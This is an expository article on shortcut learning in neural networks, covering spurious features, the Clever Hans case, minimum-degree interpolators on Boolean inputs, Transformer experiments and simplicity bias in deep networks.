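# Shortcut learning: how a model can fit all its training data while ignoring the inputs that matter

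## What it means to fit the data and ignore the relevant inputs

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model gets the right answers in training by a method that fails under other conditions. In supervised learning, a program receives many examples, each an input paired with its correct answer (the label), and adjusts a model until the model's outputs match the labels. A classifier trained this way to label cows can be accurate on new photographs but fail on a cow standing on a beach, because most of the cows in its training photographs stood on grass and it learned to detect the grass. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected such cases from medicine, language processing, game playing and hiring, and argued that they are symptoms of one problem.

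Many different functions usually fit all the training examples, and some of them ignore the inputs that matter. An example with three bits shows how.

### Four inputs seen, four unseen

In a simple example, each input has three bits, x1, x2 and x3, written as +1 or −1. The intended label is the product x1·x2, which is +1 when the first two bits match and −1 when they differ. Up to a sign, this is the XOR function. The third bit is irrelevant to the task. But if every training input satisfies x3 = x1·x2, only four of the eight possible inputs appear in training.

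| x1 | x2 | x3 | Intended label x1·x2 | "Answer x3" | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |

The rule "answer x3" is right on every training example. It ignores both bits that determine the label and is wrong on all four unseen inputs.

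An interpolator is any function that agrees with the label on every training example. A yes-or-no function of three bits gives eight answers, one for each possible input. Training fixes four of them and leaves four free, so there are 2^4 = 16 interpolators. The best, x1·x2, gets all four unseen inputs right, while the worst, x3, gets all four wrong and is also the shortest to write down. The other fourteen get one, two or three right, and each depends on all three bits.

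In general, the number of interpolators is 2 to the power of the number of unseen inputs. Ten bits give 1,024 possible inputs, so a training set that contains 1,000 of them still leaves 2^24 interpolators, almost 17 million. More data shrinks this number, but fit alone never favours one answer over the other on an unseen input. Vidal points out in *Unbiased Learner* that if a learner admits every possible function, exactly half of the functions that fit the data give each answer on any unseen input. A learner that generalises at all must prefer some interpolators to others. It may have a simplicity bias, a tendency to return a simple function among those that fit. Such a learner might return the minimum-degree interpolator, the one with the least weight on products of many bits, which in this example is x3 itself.

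Practitioners usually test a model by measuring its accuracy on data held back from training, but this test does not detect the problem. In the three-bit example, the held-out inputs come from the same four rows of the table, so x1·x2 and x3 both score 100%, and a million more examples from the same source would not separate them. The two rules can differ in accuracy only if the deployment distribution (how often inputs and labels occur in use) differs from the training distribution (how often they occur in the training data). The accuracy of "answer x3" falls to 50% if x3 is set by a coin flip in deployment, and to zero if x3 reverses its relation to the label.

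### Features, groups and the two kinds of correlation

In the example, x1 and x2 are core features, meaning parts or properties of the input that the intended answer depends on, both in training and afterwards. The bit x3 is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but is not reliably linked to it elsewhere. A shortcut is a rule that does well on the training distribution by using spurious features instead of core ones. A coordinate is a single entry of the input. When the input is made of bits, a feature can be one coordinate, but in a photograph it is usually a property of thousands of coordinates together, such as the background colour.

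*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) generalizes the example into a method for generating test data. A core function of one set of bits gives the label exactly. A less complex spurious function uses a separate set, and the remaining bits are noise. A number λ between 0.5 and 1 sets how strongly the two functions correlate. With probability λ, the method draws an input on which they agree, and otherwise one on which they disagree. The spurious function carries no information about the label at λ = 0.5 and always matches it at λ = 1, as in the table above.

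The training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label form the majority group, and those on which it disagrees form the minority group. Average accuracy hides the difference between them. If x3 agrees with the label 95% of the time, "answer x3" scores 95% on a held-out test, which looks like a good model with a little ordinary error. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse almost exactly this case, an XOR of two bits with a third, spurious bit and many noise bits besides, and spell out the score by group: 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority. (Their λ is the share of disagreements, so in their paper a smaller λ means a stronger correlation.)

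Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, exposes the rule. For data with several classes, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a group as a pair of label and spurious attribute. Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, therefore has four groups, since it shows waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. Two of these groups are in the minority. The measure is still in use, but it covers only the minority examples that someone collected. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one existing method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group shifted.

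Everything about shortcuts depends on whether λ equals 1 or falls short of it.

When the spurious feature always agrees with the label, the minority group is empty. Nothing computed from the training data can then distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule, and there are no exceptions for a training method to weight more heavily. The choice between the two rules must depend on the architecture, the training procedure, or something the designer knows and builds in. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies this case in robot policies that take a language instruction and a camera image. Training pairs task A with visual cue A and task B with cue B, and the test crosses the pairs. When told to do task A in front of cue B, a policy that follows the instruction does task A, and a policy that has learned the shortcut does task B. The study also measures a "shortcut rate", the share of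 these crossed episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. This is useful because a robot can also fail by dropping the object, which is not evidence of a shortcut.

When x3 matches the label in only some of the training examples, "answer x3" is no longer an interpolator, and a learner that fits all its data must also fit the exceptions. In the three-bit world, a single exception such as (+1, +1, −1) cuts the sixteen interpolators to eight, and all four exceptions together leave only x1·x2. But if the inputs also include a few hundred noise bits, almost every training example has a unique noise pattern. A model can then answer x3 as a rule and use the noise patterns to memorise the correct labels for the exceptions. It fits the training set perfectly but still fails on new minority examples, where x3 doesn't match the label. An overparameterised model, one with enough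 parameters to fit the training set in many different ways, has ample capacity for this.

Exceptions to the shortcut still give the learner evidence for the core function. Qiu and colleagues trained small networks on a steady supply of fresh examples, so the networks could not succeed by memorizing individual examples. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly. At λ = 1 there are no exceptions, so no amount of fresh data would have distinguished the core function from the shortcut.

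### Clever Hans and the intended solution

A famous example of a shortcut comes from Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers to sums, read words and named the day of the week for a given date. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse that autumn and published the explanation in 1907, which appeared in English as *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911).

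Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% if nobody had. For addition, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that no human knew the sum, and Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men knew the sum, he got 29 of 31. Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. People who ask a horse to count lean slightly forward and, at the right number, unintentionally jerk their heads up by a tiny amount, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw that movement.

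In machine-learning terms, the correct count was the intended label and the head movement was a spurious feature that agreed with it almost every time, because the people who questioned Hans nearly always knew the answer. More performances of the same kind could not have revealed that Hans was relying on the head movement, and neither could some seemingly stricter tests. The traveller C. G. Schillings came as a sceptic, questioned the horse in von Osten's absence, got correct answers and was convinced. Changing the questioner had not removed the head movement. Even Pfungst failed to remove the cue in one of his own tests. Hans answered 4 of 14 questions about dates correctly, and it turned out that the horse's keeper was standing by and knew those four answers.

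Geirhos and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks by sorting decision rules into nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, some of those also succeed on a held-out test from the same distribution, and only some of those succeed on data from a systematically different distribution. The intended solution belongs to the innermost set, while a shortcut passes the same-distribution test but fails on the different distribution. In their demonstration, the training pictures always showed stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could pass a same-distribution test by judging shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or using location. A plain three-layer network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects could appear anywhere. A person would have judged by shape, but nothing in the training pictures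 favours shape over the other two rules. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

### What counts as a shortcut

That concession causes much disagreement over definitions. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers and classified researchers' objections to correlations, allowing more than one per paper. The most common objection was that a correlation fails to generalise to unseen data (44%), followed by objections that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), causes social or ethical harm (28%) or differs from what a human would use (18%). Only 4% relied on the statistical meaning of "spurious", a correlation without causation.

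The causal definition is the most precise of these, but under it some correlations that people may want to keep count as spurious. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious by this definition, but a model could still predict the tides fairly well from the brightness of the night. Applying the definition also requires knowing the causes, which can rarely be learned from a fixed set of observations.

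Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure on new data, which avoids having to refer to causes but leaves open which new data count. Any correlation fails on some conceivable distribution, and if x3 continued to match x1·x2 forever, "answer x3" would be a perfectly good rule. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended. The background is spurious if the task is to name the bird from its body, but relevant if the task is to sort birds by habitat. This definition seems right, though the whole difficulty now lies in deciding what is relevant, which somebody has to do before any mathematics can start.

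Formal definitions of spurious features have trouble even with the simplest case. Ye and colleagues require that a spurious attribute occur with more than one label, which rules out perfect correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects, correctly, that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, propose a statistical test in which a feature is spurious if, given the core feature, it still carries information about the target in training but none in deployment. By that standard x3 is not spurious in the three-bit example, because x1 and x2 already determine the label and x3 adds no information. The definition suits problems where the core features predict the target imperfectly, and Tanaka and colleagues study one where relevance can be determined objectively. They predict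 which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. The algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the values without reordering them cannot affect the algorithms, but it cut the share of variation that the prediction model explained from 0.85 to 0.23.

Other researchers include ease of learning in their description of shortcuts. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input), and treat the shortcut as the more available but less predictive feature. In the three-bit example, both rules predict the training labels perfectly, so they could differ only in availability. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*,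 describe shortcuts as easy to learn but misleading, but their formal definition includes no measure of ease. It compares two features by how much differences in each affect a given model's answers beyond what the true labels warrant. They prove that if a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has a shortcut relative to it. This definition is too broad, because it counts nearly every error as shortcut learning.

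How easy a rule is to learn also depends on the learner and on how the input is represented. The rule for stars and moons is a product of two bits when the input is the shape's position, top or bottom times left or right, which has the same form as x1·x2. But with pixels as input, the rule only requires adding up the white pixels in two quarters of the picture and subtracting those in the other two. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

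## Unseen input combinations and the lowest-degree fit

When every input is a string of bits, the functions that fit the training data can be ranked precisely by complexity, with functions built from products of many bits counting as more complex than those built from single bits. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2024, first published in 2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues used this ranking to predict a trained model's output on combinations of bits that never occur in training. They predicted that several kinds of model return the minimum-degree interpolator, which is the least complex function that fits the training data, or something close to it. They proved this for three simple kinds of model and found the same behaviour in experiments with Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They also found conditions under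 which it weakens.

"Generalisation on the unseen" is a setting that divides all possible inputs into a seen part and an unseen part. The model trains on every input in the seen part, so unlucky sampling cannot cause errors there, and its behaviour on the unseen part comes from its bias towards some interpolators over others. The three-bit example from the previous section is an instance of this setting.

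### Functions as sums of products

Any function of d bits, each +1 or −1, equals a weighted sum of products of those bits, and there is only one such sum. This is the function's Fourier–Walsh expansion. It has one term for each of the 2^d subsets of the bits, and the empty subset stands for the constant 1. No bit needs to appear twice in a product, since its square is always 1. The weight on a product, its coefficient, is the average over all 2^d inputs of the function's value times the product. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

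Maj(x1, x2, x3) = ½(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3).

The degree of a product is the number of bits in it, and the degree of a function is the highest degree of any product in its expansion, so majority has degree 3. The degree profile is a finer measure that lists the total squared weight at each degree, from highest to lowest. Majority's profile is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0), for degrees 3, 2, 1 and 0. When two profiles are compared, the lower one is the one with the smaller entry at the first position from the left where they differ, so even the smallest difference at degree 3 outweighs any difference at degree 2. The minimum-degree interpolator is the interpolator with the lowest profile.

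There is always exactly one. If two different interpolators had the same profile, their average would also fit the data, and averaging two different sets of weights shrinks the sum of their squares, so the average would have a lower profile than either. (The functions here can output any number, as a neural network can, so there are infinitely many interpolators, including the sixteen with outputs of ±1 counted earlier.)

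By the same reasoning, when a core feature and a spurious feature are equally simple, the minimum-degree interpolator relies on both equally. Suppose the label is x1, and x2 always equals x1 in training. The interpolator is then ½(x1 + x2), which outputs 0 when the two bits disagree. A preference for low degree therefore favours the spurious feature when the core rule is a product of bits and the spurious rule is not, but not when the two rules are equally simple.

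### What can be added for free

Suppose some polynomial v equals zero on every seen input. Then for any function Δ, the target f and f + Δ·v agree on all the training data. To find the minimum-degree interpolator, we choose the Δ that cancels as much high-degree weight as possible.

In the three-bit example, every seen input satisfies x1x2x3 = 1, so v = 1 − x1x2x3 vanishes on the training data. Starting from the target x1x2 and choosing Δ = −x1x2 gives

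x1x2 − x1x2(1 − x1x2x3) = x3,

because the squares of x1 and x2 are 1. The profile of x1x2 is (0, 1, 0, 0) and that of x3 is (0, 0, 1, 0), so x3 is lower. A mixture such as ½x1x2 + ½x3 also fits, but any weight left on x1x2 raises the profile. The shortcut is the minimum-degree interpolator.

A model can also ignore a core feature without relying on a spurious one instead. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a bit that never changes in training. Suppose the target is x1x2 + x1x3x4 and x1 is always +1 in training. Replacing x1 with 1 gives the minimum-degree interpolator, x2 + x3x4. (The function x1x2 + x3x4 also fits and has degree 2, but its squared degree-2 coefficients sum to 2 rather than 1.) If x1 becomes −1 after training, the target changes sign but the interpolator stays the same, so the model outputs the negative of the right answer, which is wrong unless the right answer is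 zero.

For a less obvious case, take the majority of three votes, and suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. At least one of x1 and x2 is then +1, so (1 − x1)(1 − x2) = 0 on all the seen data. Expanding this gives x1x2 = x1 + x2 − 1, and multiplying by x3 gives

x1x2x3 = x1x3 + x2x3 − x3.

Substituting the right-hand side into the formula for majority removes the only term of degree 3:

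½(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3).

This formula agrees with majority on all six seen inputs but gives the wrong value on both unseen ones. At (−1, −1, +1) it gives ½(−1 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = +1, although the majority is −1. At (−1, −1, −1) it gives ½(−1 − 1 − 2 − 1 − 1) = −3, which has the right sign but three times the correct magnitude. When the first two voters both vote −1, the majority is already settled, but the sign of the formula's output still follows the third vote.

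### What has a proof

The strongest theorem concerns random-features models. Such a model passes the input through many fixed random units and trains only the weights that combine their outputs. Each unit computes σ(w·x + b), where σ is a fixed non-linear function and the entries of w and b are random numbers with variance 1/d. If the combining weights start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error converges to the interpolator whose combining weights have the smallest sum of squares.

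High-degree products require combining weights with a large sum of squares. The product x1x2 enters a unit's output multiplied by two random weights, w1 and w2, each with a typical size of 1/√d. A product of k bits therefore has a coefficient of roughly d^(−k/2) in a typical unit. To give the final function a coefficient c on that product, the combining weights need a sum of squares of order c²·d^k, so each extra bit multiplies the required sum by d. When d is large, the highest-degree terms dominate the total, and minimising the sum of squares amounts to minimising the degree profile.

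A rough calculation for the three-bit example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose the three bits are among d bits in total, and the model puts weight α on x1x2 and 1 − α on x3. Ignoring constant factors, the quantity to minimize is α²d² + (1 − α)²d, which is smallest at α = 1/(d + 1). With 15 bits, about 6% of the weight would go to the correct rule, and the share shrinks as more irrelevant bits are added. Abbe and colleagues call this residual weight "leakage".

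Their theorem assumes that the target and the condition defining the unseen inputs involve only a fixed number of bits P, while d grows without limit. It also assumes an unlimited number of random units and a function σ that can express products of up to P bits strongly enough, as the polynomial (1 + z)^P does.

The other two theorems concern linear networks, which can only compute a constant plus a weighted sum of the bits. They can lower the degree of their fit only by replacing a frozen bit with the constant 1. In a diagonal linear network, the weight on each bit is a product of two or more trained numbers, and the constant term is separate. Abbe and colleagues proved that if all these numbers start small enough, the network fits the data and its weight on the frozen bit ends up as close to zero as one likes. This happens because the constant term gets a full-sized update from the start,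 while the update to each factor of the frozen bit's weight is multiplied by the other factors, which are tiny. The constant term therefore absorbs the frozen bit's contribution before that bit's weight has had time to grow.

They proved the same result for ordinary two-layer linear networks trained by an idealised continuous form of gradient descent, if the output layer starts larger than the first layer. The result is still a conjecture for deeper networks, but an experiment with four layers supports it.

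If the target contains the term c·xk and the network has replaced it with the constant c, its output is off by 2c whenever xk = −1, and the squared error is 4c². The error is therefore largest for the bits that matter most to the answer. Because xk never varied in training, the training error gives no information about c.

No theorem of this kind covers Transformers. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, describe the evidence for a minimum-degree preference as limited to experiments and much simpler architectures. They prove a bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with the number of products in the target and with the cube of its degree. The bound assumes an idealised learner that finds solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights. It also applies only to new inputs drawn from the training distribution, so it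 doesn't establish what a Transformer does with combinations that distribution never produces.

### Transformers on fifteen bits

Abbe and colleagues therefore tested Transformers directly. They trained a 12-layer encoder, in which every position can draw information from every other position, on every seen combination of 15 input bits. They then computed the Fourier–Walsh coefficients of the function it had learned, and repeated each experiment ten times.

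One target was x1x2 − 1.25·x2x3 + 1.5·x3x1, with training restricted to inputs where x1x2x3 = 1. Each term repeats the three-bit example with a different weight, and the Transformer learned something very close to x3 − 1.25·x1 + 1.5·x2. Another target was x1x2, with the pair (−1, −1) missing from training. The minimum-degree interpolator is x1 + x2 − 1, and the Transformer again came very close to it. On the missing pair, the interpolator outputs −3, while the correct answer is +1.

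The last target function tested whether a Transformer would learn a symmetrical function rather than a low-degree one. It arranges fifteen bits in a ring and adds up the products of every three neighbouring bits, so rotating the ring doesn't change its value. Training left out every input that begins (−1, −1, −1), so on the training data the product x1x2x3 can be replaced by terms of degree 2 or less. The Transformer learned that replacement and kept the other fourteen products, which broke the symmetry.

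Its squared error was 8.14, close to the 8 that the exact minimum-degree interpolator would have over all inputs. When Abbe and colleagues added a penalty for changing the output when the positions were randomly shuffled, the error fell to 0.95. The designer has to supply this symmetry, and the penalty encouraged more symmetry than the target has, since the target is unchanged by rotations but not by every shuffle.

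### A mask that restores the product

In *Making Transformers Logical* (2026), Ma, Gordon and colleagues trained smaller, four-layer Transformers on the same kinds of task. For the product of two bits, the default network scored 100% on seen inputs and 0% on unseen ones in all five runs. They then added an adjustable number to each attention score, which determines how much one position draws from another. These numbers acted as a mask, starting strongly negative for pairs of positions that should not interact. For the two-bit product, the mask let only the first two bits interact, and accuracy on unseen inputs rose to 100%.

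The table gives their average results for three tasks. The last column is calculated from the formulas above, assuming the test counts all inputs equally.

| Task | Unseen accuracy, default | Unseen accuracy, with mask | Squared error, default | Squared error of the exact minimum-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two bits | 0% | 100% | 1.41 | 4 |
| Majority of three bits | 60% | 100% | 0.35 | 1 |
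| Ring of triple products | 4% | 99% | 4.00 | 8 |

The default networks erred in the predicted direction, but by less than the exact minimum-degree interpolator. For the two-bit product, an average squared error of 1.41 implies an output of about −1.4 on the missing pair, whereas the interpolator outputs −3. Both outputs have the wrong sign, so both score 0% accuracy. On majority, the exact interpolator gets one of the two unseen vote patterns right, so it would score 50%. Four runs at 50% and one at 100% would produce the reported average of 60% and standard deviation of 22 points.

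Several controls show that the content of the mask was responsible. Masks that started at random values or at zero left accuracy on unseen combinations at 0% for the two-bit product, so extra parameters alone did not help. A correct mask held fixed during training averaged 80%, with a spread that matches four successes and one complete failure. The strength of the mask also mattered. The network scored 0% with starting values of ±1 or ±5, averaged 59% with ±10, and reached 100% every time only with ±20.

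Ma and colleagues also wrote the same attention pattern into the network's ordinary attention weights before training. The starting pattern was just as accurate, but training soon overwrote it, and accuracy on unseen combinations stayed at 0%.

To design these masks, Ma and colleagues had to know which bits determine the label and how to combine them correctly. For majority, they also had to know that the wrong solution, the minimum-degree interpolator, uses products of pairs of bits, so that they could block attention between different bits and keep the network from forming those products. They acknowledge that this is "in effect an oracle assumption", which is reasonable in logic or arithmetic but much less so in language. Someone who knows this much about a Boolean task could usually write down the answer, so the experiment is more useful as evidence of what Transformers can be made to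 learn than as a practical remedy.

It is also unclear why the mask works for the two-bit product. The wrong function, x1 + x2 − 1, depends on the same two bits as the product, so a mask that selects those bits does not rule it out. Ma and colleagues explain why the pattern survives training, but say much less about why it should lead to the product rather than the sum.

The mask was less successful on the task most like the three-bit example, the weighted sum of products with x1x2x3 = 1 throughout training. Even with the right mask, the network's squared error on unseen inputs was still 5.4, down from 15.0 without it. The intended function would have an error of zero, and the exact minimum-degree interpolator would have an error of 19.25.

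### Where the preference weakens

The prediction depends on details of the network, such as its non-linear function. The most common one is ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Random ReLU units express products of three, five or seven bits unusually weakly, so a product of three bits is about as hard to express as a product of four. Abbe and colleagues tested this with the target x1x2x3 + x1x4x5x6 and x1 frozen at +1. The model replaced x1x2x3 with x2x3, as predicted, but it split the other term equally between x4x5x6 and x1x4x5x6 because neither was easier to express.

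Ordinary feed-forward networks had more leakage than Transformers. So did mean-field networks, which are very wide two-layer networks scaled so that the hidden units change during training. When the inputs grew from 15 to 40 bits, leakage fell in the random-features model, as the theory predicts, but not in these networks. Raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) also increased leakage, but in the feed-forward network the low-degree terms kept more than half the weight at every learning rate that allowed stable training.

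One-directional attention, which most language models use, can also weaken the preference. Abbe and colleagues trained Transformers in which each position could draw only on earlier ones, with no explicit information about position, on products of two bits with one bit frozen. Leakage was 15% or less in six of the eight placements they tried and about half in the other two. For x1x2, leakage was 55% with the first bit frozen and almost zero with the second frozen. Adding position information reduced the worst case to 17%. They don't explain the pattern.

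A sharper disagreement arises when every input bit is relevant. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports that the minimum-degree account predicts the wrong function for a Transformer learning the logical AND of all the input bits. The paper proposes measuring simplicity instead by the length of a program in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations resemble what Transformers can easily compute.

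Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case. In their own tests with a product of four bits, one of them frozen, a Transformer came close to the true function when the input contained only those four bits. With a few irrelevant bits added, it learned the minimum-degree interpolator instead. For a product of two bits, the preference for that interpolator was strong even without many irrelevant bits. The reply seems fair, since real inputs usually contain plenty of irrelevant material, but it also means that degree alone does not determine what a Transformer learns.

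The restriction to two values per coordinate turns out to matter more. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, gave a Transformer inputs whose coordinates could be −1, 0 or 1. The target was x1x2, and in training at least one of the two was always 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is again x1 + x2 − 1. The Transformer instead settled very close to

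½(x1 + x2 − x1² + x1x2 − x2² + x1²x2²),

which has degree 4. Of the four unseen pairs, this function gets only (0, 0) right and outputs −1 on the other three, where the correct answers are 0, 0 and +1. The straight-line formula would have been wrong on all four, with outputs down to −3. So the Transformer did not follow the minimum-degree rule, and it did not learn multiplication either.

At a learning rate ten times smaller, which had produced the minimum-degree interpolator on bits, the network had still not settled after six million steps, and its weight on x1x2 was not negligible. The learning rate may also explain the leakage in Ma and colleagues' default networks, because most of them trained at rates 10 to 100 times higher than this smaller rate.

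Random-features models depart from the rule in even simpler cases. Pushkin and colleagues studied coordinates that take three or more values, with x1 always 1 in training and the constant 1 as the target. They proved that a model with σ(z) = (1 + z)² learns (2/5)x1 + 3/5, which depends on x1 even though the constant 1 fits the training data equally well. The preference for low degree returns if the random weights inside the units shrink towards zero while the number of coordinates stays fixed, or if the values are encoded as equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, the natural extension of ±1. The minimum-degree theory thus relies on a special feature of bits, and applying it directly to pixels or measurements would be a mistake.

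### Inputs longer than those in training

A model trained on short problems often fails on longer ones of the same kind, partly because some input bits are frozen during training. A short input can be written as a long one by filling the extra positions with +1, so training on short inputs keeps the later bits fixed at +1. A learner biased toward low-degree functions will ignore those bits.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* that a random-features model cannot extend correctly to any target that depends on positions beyond the training length. They also proved that no learner can succeed on every task of this kind, because short inputs carry no information about what the extra positions contribute. For example, a program that has learned addition only from three-digit numbers needs an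 additional assumption to treat the fourth digit like the other three.

Abbe and colleagues analysed another version, in which the input length stays the same but training inputs contain at most r bits equal to −1. Any function on such inputs has exactly one interpolator of degree r or less. When r = 1, the interpolator for the product of three bits is x1 + x2 + x3 − 2. At the unseen input (−1, −1, +1), it outputs −3, while the product is +1.

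The errors are much larger for longer products. If the target is a product of k bits, with k greater than r, the mean squared error of the minimum-degree interpolator is more than the square of the binomial coefficient "k − 1 choose r". For a product of 15 bits and r = 6, the error is more than 3,003², or about nine million, even though the target is always +1 or −1. When Abbe and colleagues lowered r in experiments with a feed-forward network on 15 bits, the weight on the full product fell and the weight on low-degree terms rose.

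The preference for low-degree functions can also help a network learn. If training starts with inputs that contain few −1s and gradually adds inputs with more, each stage gives the network a low-degree function to extend. A network trained in this order learned the product of 30 bits, while the same network failed with up to 100,000 examples in ordinary order.

A model's architecture can supply information about longer inputs that the training data lacks. Chen and colleagues studied a simplified form of attention in which only positions matter. If the model has separate parameters for each position, the interactions among positions beyond the training length get zero weight. If the parameters depend only on the distance between two positions, whatever the model learns early in the string also applies later. The model then extends correctly to longer strings if and only if every distance the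 target uses appeared in training. Both versions still learn a minimum-degree interpolator, but the architecture changes the basic functions used to count degree.

Transformers therefore do not always fail on longer inputs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* conjectures that they extend to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task, and reports the first strong results of this kind on products of bits and on addition for Transformers trained from scratch. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes a later proof that makes the conjecture precise by identifying exactly which formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules) Transformers can learn to recognise at any length. However, the proof assumes an idealised learning procedure and does not establish how long the training strings must be.

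In the analysis in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), the number of training examples determines how reliably the data pin down the target, while the length of the longest examples determines how far the model will extrapolate. A few long strings can therefore be more useful than many short ones with the same total amount of text. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for an earlier finding that a tiny share of long examples can greatly improve performance on long inputs. For example, if the training data include a few five-digit sums among the three-digit ones, a model that ignores everything after the third digit can no longer fit all the data.

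## Why simple functions are favoured, and how much data changes the choice

The minimum-degree theory covers inputs made of bits, but two other accounts explain the preference for simple functions more generally. According to the first, most settings of a network's parameters compute simple functions, so a search for any setting that fits the data will probably end at a simple one. The second treats learning as data compression. A complex rule takes more information to describe than a simple one, so it is favoured only if it predicts the labels well enough to offset the longer description. This account also estimates how many examples a learner needs before it stops using a shortcut.

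### Networks with random parameters

Many parameter settings of a network compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this imbalance in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network took seven bits as input and had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. Seven bits give 128 inputs and therefore 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38), almost all of which the network could express. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings, without training, and counted how often each function appeared.

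A function's probability was roughly inversely proportional to its rank when functions are ordered from most to least common. The fitted formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% per draw and the rarest a probability about 39 orders of magnitude lower. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly not produce the same one twice.

The common functions were all simple. The ideal measure here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function's list of outputs, but no algorithm can compute it. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a substitute based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files. They wrote out the 128 outputs in a fixed order and gave the list a lower score the more it repeated earlier patterns. The results fit an upper bound from information theory,

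P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of drawing the function f, K(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound limits how common a complex function can be. It doesn't prove that simple functions are common, which is why the experiment was necessary.

A single unit shows where the imbalance comes from. Suppose it outputs the sign of w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3 + b, with all four parameters drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. It computes x3 whenever w3 exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other three parameters, which has probability 1/48. It never computes x1x2, because no weighted sum of the bits has the right sign on all eight inputs. A larger network can compute x1x2, but only with a suitable combination of weights across several units.

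These are facts about untrained networks. Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters in small steps using a few examples at a time. To apply the facts to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD is roughly equally likely to reach any of the parameter settings that fit the data. Under this assumption, the more of these settings produce a given function, the more likely training is to arrive at it.

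All these networks had about the same bias towards simple functions, so the link between simplicity and good generalisation could still have another cause. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the strength of the bias. They used ten-layer networks with tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and +1. In such networks, larger initial weights weaken the bias by making complex functions more common. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit those 64 training examples. On simple targets, networks whose initial weights had a spread of 1 generalised much better than networks with a spread of 8. On very complex targets, both did badly. The more strongly biased networks also tended to settle on functions simpler than the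 target, as happens in shortcut learning.

Even the networks with large initial weights strongly favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This was not enough to offset the number of functions with complexity K, which grows as 2^K. The probability of each function must fall at least as fast as 2^(−K) to stop complex functions from dominating as a group. If it falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions 100 bits more complex are together about 1,000 (2^10) times as likely. The networks with small initial weights came close to the 2^(−K) rate.

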